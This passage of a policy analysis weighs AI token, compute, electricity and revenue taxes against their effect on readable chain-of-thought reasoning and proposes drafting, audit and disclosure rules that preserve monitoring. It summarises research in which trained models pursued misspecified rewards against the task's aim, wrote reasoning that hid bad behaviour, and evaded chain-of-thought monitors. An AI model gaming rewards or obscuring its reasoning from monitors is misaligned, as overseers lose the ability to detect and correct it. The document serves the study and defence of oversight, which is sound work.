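Irwin and colleagues would welcome a combination of token and FLOP taxes. How much the contract-review company saved by its redesign would depend on how the law combined them. If the company owed both levies at half rate, its tax would fall by 50%, to $250,000. If it owed the larger of the two levies at full rate, its tax would fall by only 20%, to $400,000. H.R. 10044 also uses the larger of two amounts, but it compares token value with revenue.

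### Training and work outside the count

Faivre and Cen, of Carnegie Mellon University, object to token taxes for a different reason. A tax on tokens or on API use (the programming connection through which companies send requests to a model) covers customers' use of the model and the products they build on it, but misses most of the training that produced the model. They also warn that such a tax could lead firms to move development to computing that bypasses APIs or avoids tokens. Latent reasoning would be one example.

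Taxing training would close the gap they describe, but it could make reasoning harder to monitor. A compute levy would raise the cost of every answer the model generates during reinforcement learning, so the developer would have more reason to reward brevity in the training that shapes how the model writes.

A tax on API use could also push customers to develop their own AI. Faivre and Cen think a low rate would limit this, because building a model from scratch is too expensive for a company that only uses AI as a tool. Their argument is weaker when a company can download an open-weight model and skip most of the building. They suggest pairing the tax with one on data centres, which would also cover some in-house development.

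Another of their options is a tax on purchases of computing, such as rented server time. It would cover both training and use, and it would cost the same whether or not a model wrote out its reasoning. But a technology company that used its own data centres would owe nothing, while a bank that rented $10 million of server time for the same work would pay $500,000 at a 5% rate. Faivre and Cen say a government could tax internal use too, but only at a fixed charge per unit, since internal use has no price.

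### Electricity

Electricity is easier to measure than computation because utilities already meter it. Representative Andrea Salinas's proposed *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would tax data centres with a capacity above 1 megawatt at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The bill covers any facility that mainly holds equipment to process, store or transmit digital information, so it would tax streaming video at the same rate as AI, and AI training at the same rate as customer use.

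Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, which implies a tax on 176 billion kilowatt-hours. It would have a tiny effect on reasoning. The eight-chip Nvidia server in Wani and colleagues' estimate costs about $23 an hour to own and run. If the server and its cooling draw 15 kilowatts, the tax is 15 cents an hour, or 0.7% of that cost. At 1,000 tokens per second, it adds about 4 cents per million tokens. Under the formula, a provider that weighs running cost would shorten reasoning by 0.4%.

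A higher rate would shorten reasoning more, but still not by much. To raise the $10 billion a year that Cuban expects from tokens, a tax on the same electricity would need a rate of about 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would add 3.7% to the server's running cost and shorten reasoning by 2.4%. The effect stays small partly because the tax also falls on data centres that don't run AI, which also makes it a poor way to charge AI companies in particular.

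An electricity tax's main weakness is that it depends on where the computation happens. The same chain of thought takes more electricity in a hot place, where cooling is harder, and none of that electricity is taxable if the data centre is abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move computing to wherever the tax is lowest. Wamhoff and colleagues add that some data centres generate their own power, which utilities don't monitor. Salinas's bill taxes all electricity a data centre uses, which would include this power, but tax officials would need a reading from the operator's own meter.

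The bill's threshold also creates a step like those in the window tax. A data centre drawing just over the 1-megawatt limit all year would use about 8.76 million kilowatt-hours and owe about $87,600, while one at the limit would owe nothing. Small operators might split their sites or stay just below the limit, but the largest AI data centres are hundreds of times too big for that.

Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress, approving what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The deal sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years and caps collections at $600 million a year, according to Particle News' *Virginia Democrats strike deal to temporarily tax data center power*. Collections would reach the cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, beyond which data centres as a group would have no tax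 reason to save power. The deal also kept sales-tax exemptions for data centres worth nearly $2 billion a year, more than three times the most the new tax can raise.

### Data-centre receipts

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to tax data centres' revenue and use the money to help workers. In August, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) described a tax on the gross receipts of operators in the United States, at a "low single-digit rate". Wyden published draft legislative text on 23 October, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) announced.

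The August plan addresses the problem that Faivre and Cen identified with internal use. When a company runs its own AI service in its own data centre, no money changes hands for the computing. The staff would use the centre's costs, including a share of the buildings and equipment, rent, wages and electricity, to estimate its minimum receipts, and then add a profit margin. The operator would owe tax on the larger of this minimum and its actual receipts. The rule would apply to the largest operators, for example those with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets. It would also apply where one customer uses more than half of a centre's output and spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services.

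Because these costs are mostly fixed, the minimum would barely change with what a model writes. Suppose a data centre's yearly costs are $800 million for buildings and equipment, $50 million for rent and wages, and $150 million for electricity. With a 10% margin, the minimum is $1.1 billion, and a 3% tax on it is $33 million. If the models in the data centre used 20% less computation, electricity would fall to $120 million and the tax to about $32 million, a cut of only 3%. Moving the same computation out of text would not reduce the tax, and to cut it by 20% the operator would need a data centre a fifth smaller.

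The plan would exclude small corporate IT departments and small local operators that don't sell to the biggest cloud companies. For all but the largest operators, it would also exempt the share of a centre's assets that predates 2024. Such an operator with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less. The staff left open how to treat foreign data centres, though they would tax services that data centres in space provide to American customers.

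Three Tax Foundation economists whom Leddy quotes think Wyden's plan may push data-centre investment overseas because it leaves out foreign centres. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supports the receipts tax but wants the committee to consider adding an excise on data centres' energy use. The rate could depend partly on whether the operator lowers electricity prices for households. Such a discount would reward operators for making power cheaper for their neighbours without rewarding shorter reasoning.

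### AI revenue and profit

A tax on AI revenue is simple to apply when a company sells only AI, but harder when it sells AI as part of a larger product. If an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller could attribute $2 of the price to AI, or $10. A 3% levy would collect 6 cents in the first case and 30 cents in the second, so the seller has a reason to choose the smaller figure.

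Faivre and Cen expect firms to relabel activities or split into separate companies if the law taxes AI specifically. One of their suggestions is that the government could treat a product as AI for tax purposes if the company markets it as AI. That would discourage inflated claims, but it might also lead companies to stop using the term without changing their products.

The larger gap in a revenue levy is internal use. A laboratory whose own agents write its code and run its experiments may use enormous numbers of tokens without selling any of them. The levy would collect nothing until the laboratory sold something the agents helped to make. That would cost the government money, but the levy would give the laboratory no reason to shorten the agents' reasoning. This is an advantage for monitoring, because unauthorised actions inside a laboratory are among those that monitors most need to catch.

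A profits tax has an even weaker connection to reasoning, but it would currently raise little from the companies that develop the models. In October 2026 Ramzanali noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not profitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia do make large profits from AI infrastructure and products, but they were among the six largest recipients of federal tax breaks in 2025, with $75 billion between them. Ramzanali cites ITEP figures that put Microsoft's effective federal tax rate at 2.4% and Amazon's at 1.4%, against a statutory rate of 21%.

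Companies can also book their profits in low-tax countries. Wamhoff and colleagues describe several bills that would tax offshore profits when foreign governments tax them too little. Deciding which profits come from AI is another difficulty. Faivre and Cen mention requiring companies to put their AI work in a dedicated subsidiary, or taxing only profits above a normal level.

### The case for broader taxes

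Many tax specialists would rather not tax AI separately. They would change the taxes that already apply to everyone, partly because AI may shrink the base those taxes depend on. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Ramzanali. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

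Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 (an illustrative value), labour taxes can raise at most 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and at most 18% when capital receives 80%.

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption for an economy in which people earn less from work but still do most of the consuming. Unlike taxes on capital, consumption taxes preserve the incentive to save and don't discourage investment in AI. If AI systems came to use much of the economy's output themselves, governments would have to tax AI capital directly. Irwin and colleagues take the argument about consumption as support for a token tax on final sales. But a general value-added tax (VAT) also taxes consumption, and it doesn't require counting tokens.

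A VAT would have little effect on reasoning. Businesses can normally reclaim the VAT they pay, so the tax would not change what a software firm pays for an extra token. Most consumers pay for chatbots by subscription, so their tax would not depend on reasoning length either.

Patel and Gordon of Brookings argue for broadly revising how the United States taxes capital, because AI's gains are likely to keep going to capital income, which is already taxed less than wages. The ITEP brief sets out several ways to do this without recommending one. For example, Congress could tax wealthy investors on the yearly rise in the value of their shares, even if they don't sell.

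It could also end the immediate deduction for equipment. At the 21% corporate rate, a profitable company that spends $500,000 on a machine can cut its tax bill by $105,000 in the first year. If it pays an employee the same sum over ten years, it saves $10,500 in tax each year. Ending the deduction would make chips more expensive for profitable companies. This would affect reasoning much as a small compute levy would, by raising the cost of computation whether or not the model wrote its reasoning out.

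The Tax Foundation disagrees with ITEP about the deduction. Its economists want businesses to recover the cost of all investments under the same rules, and would capture AI's gains by taxing the resulting profits. Neither organization's approach depends on the number of tokens.

Supporters of a specific AI tax reply that broad taxes come too late. A developer may lose money for years while its customers replace staff, and under current law investors owe nothing on rising shares until they sell them. Some broad proposals address this delay, including a yearly tax on share gains and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. The bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a single levy and put it in a public fund. Wamhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay each American around $1,000 in its first year. Since the companies would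 owe this tax only once, in shares, they could not reduce it later by shortening their models' reasoning.

The other reply is that broad taxes have too little to do with displaced work. Faivre and Cen point out that a profits tax charges a company for doing well, even if it has not replaced anyone. Such a tax also lets employers keep the payroll tax they save by replacing staff. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing companies' AI use, either per token or as a share of what the company spends.

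But AI use is an imperfect sign of displacement too. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer new associates without laying anyone off. The firm might instead use the same number of tokens to take on more cases with the same staff. A tax on tokens or on AI spending would charge the firm the same amount either way.

### Matching the base to the purpose

In August, Gordon and Patel complained in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate had "jumped to 'which tax?'" before lawmakers had decided what they wanted to achieve. Faivre and Cen offer a way to connect the choice of tax to its goal. A tax meant to discourage harm should fall on something close to the harm that the taxpayer can reduce, while one meant to share gains can fall on the gains themselves, even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

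Cuban wants to relieve the power grid, so an electricity tax suits his purpose better than a token levy. A flat token levy charges the same for a token from a small, efficient model as for one from a model that uses many times the power. The developer in the earlier example, whose loop cut the text but increased computation, would also pay less under a token levy but more under an electricity tax.

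Weinberg, Steyer and McMorrow mainly want money for workers or public services. A levy on AI revenue could raise it with much less effect on reasoning than a per-token levy. Casar also wants to slow automation. A percentage tax on what companies spend on AI would make adoption more expensive, and it would not reward shorter reasoning where companies pay a fixed fee.

A government with both aims could combine the revenue levy and the electricity tax. With each at half its rate, the contract-review company would owe $500,000 before the redesign and $450,000 after it. The $50,000 saving would come entirely from using less electricity, and the company would save nothing by moving the same computation out of text.

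## Write the levy so that readable reasoning is not penalised, and check its effects

A legislature may still keep tokens in the tax base, because providers already count them and a token levy can be charged wherever customers use a model. Careful drafting can remove much of the incentive to shorten or hide reasoning, though developers could exploit a weakness in every protective clause.

### Charge a percentage of what the customer pays

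The simplest change is to charge a percentage of the token price instead of a flat sum per token. This avoids taxing cheap models disproportionately, and developers can't reduce the levy by using larger tokens if the price per token rises to match.

The percentage should apply to the subscription fee for customers who subscribe, because a levy on the list price of the tokens they use would still reward shorter reasoning. H.R. 10044 leaves this choice to the Treasury. A drafter could settle it in the statute by defining value as the amount the customer pays.

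This clause doesn't help customers who pay by the token, because every reasoning token they avoid still saves them a little tax. A provider could also sell finished work at a fixed price and argue that the sale includes no token charge.

### Exempt reasoning tokens

If the law exempted reasoning tokens, a model could reason for longer without raising the tax, but developers would want to label as much text as possible as reasoning. Suppose the 162-token answer in OpenAI's sample request consists of a 60-token script and 102 tokens of explanation. The model could move the explanation into its reasoning, and a provider that displays reasoning, as Together AI does, could still show it to the customer. The taxed output would fall by 63%, though the customer would read the same text. The law could prevent this by exempting only reasoning that customers never see, but providers that now display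 reasoning would then have a tax reason to hide it.

The exemption also leaves answers taxed, so developers might reward terse answers during training. That could change the reasoning even if it isn't directly rewarded. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, found a similar effect in safety training. OpenAI had suggested keeping chains of thought monitorable by training only against output monitors. The paper shows that this can still produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper's two countermeasures improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance.

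Rewarding short answers could shorten reasoning in the same two ways, but this is an inference, because the paper studied safe-looking answers, not short ones.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that depended only on the answer and conflicted with the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. Some answers ran to three times the limit while the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model pursued the reward against the task's stated aim. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", although the reward did not depend on length. Yan and Hewitt did not test a reward for answers shorter than the prompt requested.

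They also found a partial remedy. Another model inferred from the training records what the reward favoured, and the researchers added its description to half of the prompts in a new training run. The monitor then caught 85% of cases, though it raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on one task. A developer that rewards short answers already knows what it is rewarding, so it could try the same method without the inference step.

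### Count latent steps as tokens

A law could treat each unwritten reasoning step as a token. If a model fed its hidden state back 1,024 times instead of writing 1,024 reasoning tokens, its developer would owe the same tax. Looping is harder to convert into tokens. For the 40-layer network that runs half its layers twice, the law might count each token as 1.5 tokens.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) offer a more general measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers, so adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. They calculate that the smallest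 Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662.

A levy proportional to these figures would tax a token from the largest Gemma 2.6 times as much as one from the smallest, even though both models write out their reasoning. To tax only hidden reasoning, a drafter should therefore count repeated passes but not ordinary layers.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by revising it over several passes. Its estimated depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate results are uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if they are interpretable. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens, multiplied by relative depth, would come to $14.30 in the first case and 55 cents in the second.

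Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a definition that a statute could borrow. A token counts as an interpretable step only if three conditions hold:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand.
- The developer has not expanded the output to include other things, such as hidden states.
- The developer has not modified the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

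An evaluator can apply this test before training begins, using the architecture, the training plan and the intended deployment. But by design, the test does not count length penalties, even ones strong enough to make the text illegible, so it would detect a model that feeds back hidden states and miss one trained to write in shorthand.

Counting latent steps also requires facts about a model's design that companies usually keep secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could verify a company's reported depth without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. That might be enough to confirm that a model is roughly twice as deep as a known open-weight one, but a tax authority would need a more exact figure that it could defend in court.

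### Refund the levy on readable reasoning

A tax credit could refund the levy on reasoning that passes a monitorability test. Developers would then owe no extra tax for long, readable reasoning but would still be taxed on shorthand that failed the test.

Longer reasoning generally scores better on OpenAI's tests, so developers might pad it to reach the pass mark. Suppose 1,000 tokens of reasoning would narrowly fail, but 1,500 would pass and be exempt from the levy. At a levy of 50 cents per million tokens, adding the extra 500 would save the developer 0.05 cents in tax. On a model that costs 50 cents per million tokens to run, generating them costs 0.025 cents, so padding saves money. On a model that costs $5 per million, it costs 0.25 cents, five times the tax saved.

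Training to the test is harder to prevent. A credit would pay developers to score the chain of thought directly in training, which Korbak and colleagues list as a threat to monitoring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) does not prescribe particular tests for public reports, partly so that developers have less to game. A tax authority has less freedom to leave the tests open, because a company has to know in advance how the government will calculate its bill.

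Instead of rewarding a score, a safer credit would refund part of the levy to developers that let qualified outside evaluators read the raw reasoning and publish what they find. The refund would be the same whether the findings were good or bad, so developers would have no tax reason to make the reasoning look better. The credit would not stop monitorability from declining, but outsiders would be more likely to notice.

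### Set a minimum based on revenue

A minimum tax based on revenue, like the one in H.R. 10044, limits how much a company can save by using fewer tokens. Suppose a subscription company with $100 million in revenue owes the larger of 50 cents per million tokens and 3% of revenue. If its models process 10 trillion tokens, it owes $5 million. It can lower that to $3 million by cutting its tokens to 6 trillion, but cutting further would not reduce its tax.

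The minimum gives the least protection to cheap models, where a flat levy creates the strongest incentive. The minimum equals the per-token levy when a company earns $16.67 per million tokens. Companies that earn more pay the minimum, and those that earn less pay by the token. Raising the minimum to 10% of revenue would lower this threshold to $5, but many more companies would then be paying a tax on revenue.

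Setting the levy as a percentage of what customers actually pay is the safest of these clauses to start with, because it doesn't require a legal definition of reasoning or a test of its quality.

### Audit the count

A levy on token counts also needs a way to verify them. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running a model collect its token count and apply up to three checks, moving to the next only if one fails.

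The first is a black-box check, in which auditors compare the developer's report with the cloud company's logs but cannot see inside the model. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to develop watermarks, or hidden patterns in text, that could verify the token count and identify the model. They also suggest secure hardware that would let auditors confirm the count while the model runs. Existing methods for estimating hidden reasoning from outside are imprecise, and a dishonest provider can manipulate them.

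If the black-box check fails, the company pays according to a norm, the average number of tokens that type of model uses per run. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway and would set separate norms for different languages.

The last resort is a white-box audit, in which the company must show outside auditors how the model generates its output. Companies would resist this because it would expose trade secrets. But Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that it is the only one of the three methods that would work today. It is also the only one likely to count latent steps, because logs of written tokens don't include them.

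A fixed norm removes the reward for shortening a run. Suppose the levy is 50 cents per million tokens and every run is charged as if it used the norm of 10,000 tokens. A developer then trains its model to use 6,000 tokens per run. The table compares a norm based on that model alone with one based on a category in which the developer accounts for a tenth of all runs.

| | Tokens the model uses | Levy per run, norm for this model alone | Levy per run, norm for the category |
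|---|---|---|---|
| Before shortening | 10,000 | 0.50 cents | 0.50 cents |
| After shortening, old norm | 6,000 | 0.50 cents | 0.50 cents |
| After the norm is updated | 6,000 | 0.30 cents | 0.48 cents |

The developer saves nothing until the commission in charge updates the norm from observed use. If the norm covers only its own model, the developer then saves 0.2 cents per run. If the norm covers the shared category, it falls only to 9,600 tokens, so the developer saves 0.02 cents per run, and its competitors save the same without changing anything.

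Broad categories and infrequent updates therefore protect reasoning best, but they make the tax less accurate. A company whose model uses 2,000 tokens per run would pay five times what it would owe under a true count. New models pose another problem. If the commission based a new model's norm on its first few months of use, the developer could train the model to be brief before launch and benefit almost immediately.

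Irwin and colleagues would tax a run at the normal token count only when a company reports suspiciously few tokens, so developers could still save some tax by shortening reasoning. With a norm of 10,000 tokens and a threshold of 8,000, cutting a run from 10,000 tokens to 8,000 would save 20% of the levy, but cutting it to 7,900 would save nothing because the company would be charged for 10,000. Developers could also lower their tax by combining several tasks into one run, so the law would have to define a run.

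### Distinguish recounting, shortening and latent reasoning

A fall in token counts after a levy takes effect won't by itself show that the levy has done harm, because developers also shorten reasoning for other reasons. A training method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cut a small model's average reasoning by 25%, from 4,676 tokens to 3,486, without any levy or loss of accuracy. The estimated reduction from a 10% surcharge is 6%. Evaluators should track reasoning tokens per task at equal accuracy, using the same tasks each time.

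They should also record how many characters of reasoning the model writes and how much computation it uses per declared token. When declared tokens per task fall, these two figures help identify the cause:

| Characters of reasoning per task | Computation per declared token | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | Larger tokens |
| About the same | Higher | Tokens left out of the tax return |
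| Lower | About the same | Shorter reasoning |
| Lower | Higher | Latent reasoning, looping or a larger network |

Suppose a model's reasoning falls from 10,000 tokens per task to 5,000, the number of characters also halves, and computation per token rises by 60%. The model now writes half as much but uses only 20% less computation. An evaluator would need to know the model's architecture to tell whether the extra computation per token comes from latent reasoning or a larger network. Evaluators should also record the language, because a switch from English to Chinese could reduce the character count without shortening the reasoning.

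Shorter reasoning harms monitoring only if monitors catch less. Evaluators should run the same monitor on the same tasks before and after the levy, because a better monitor could hide a decline in the reasoning. They should also test a monitor that sees only the model's actions, to measure what Davies and Bearman call uplift, the improvement a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. If uplift falls while the action-only monitor does as well as before, the reasoning has become less useful, but if it falls because that monitor has improved, the reasoning may be as informative as before.

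Comparing taxed and untaxed countries would help isolate the levy's effect on reasoning effort and routing, which can differ between markets. It would work poorly for changes in training. If a developer sold the same model everywhere and trained it to be brief because of an American levy, its reasoning would be shorter in Europe too, and the comparison would show no difference.

To study how the levy affects training, evaluators could compare models that it affects to different degrees. A flat levy should shorten GPT-6 Luna's reasoning far more than GPT-6.2 Astra's. If both models' reasoning shrank by the same proportion, the levy would probably not be the main cause. Evaluators could also use exempt open-weight models as a comparison, though these may gain customers with different needs when the levy takes effect.

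Evaluators need measurements from before the levy. According to PRIA, H.R. 10044's rules on covered transactions would take effect a year after enactment, which would leave time to collect this data. But developers could start adapting as soon as the bill passed, so the first measurements should come before the final vote. The bill would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work. Congress could fund monitorability tests in the same way.

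Outsiders can measure prices, accuracy, answers and billed tokens. When a developer withholds the full text of its models' reasoning, outsiders cannot count its characters or run a monitor on it. Developers also hold the records of length penalties in training, internal token use and, for most closed models, architecture. A cloud company can measure the computation used by models it hosts, but when a developer runs its models in its own data centres, only the developer has those figures. Davies and Bearman expect developers to be much less willing to disclose their training methods than their test results, so a levy law would have to require developers to disclose these records.

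### What developers have committed to

Developers' existing promises are too loose to fill this gap. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers report monitorability results "as appropriate" and, "all else equal", avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". With those qualifiers, a company could leave its results unreported, train its chains of thought to look nice, and still say it had followed the brief.

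Korbak and colleagues wrote their position paper as individuals, so it doesn't bind their employers either. They also caution that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out training methods that would make models safer. A legislature should therefore be able to revise any monitorability rule it attaches to a levy.

Davies and Bearman quote similarly cautious statements from developers about access. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw chains of thought with evaluators when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is "highly relevant" to assessing risk. Several developers have gone further in practice and given the evaluator METR raw chains of thought from internal models for a pilot risk assessment.

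In an audit of public disclosures up to mid-October 2026, Davies and Bearman rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on five indicators. All three fully reported uplift but only partly reported the other four: outside access to reasoning and architecture, readability, faithfulness, and how often monitors catch harmful behaviour. The companies used different tests, so their results are hard to compare. OpenAI disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this to suggest that reputational pressure may not be enough.

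Newer proposals are more demanding. Redwood Research wants companies to publish evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts check the unredacted results. Its proposal would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. In an essay summarised by Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability has not suffered. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring could become more important to public safety and national security as AI takes on higher-stakes work.

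A levy could make some of this reporting compulsory. A credit for outside access would bind only the companies that claimed it, but every company that owed the levy would have to file a tax return. The law could require the return to state the number of characters of reasoning per task, the computation per token and the results of monitorability tests, and could penalise false figures.
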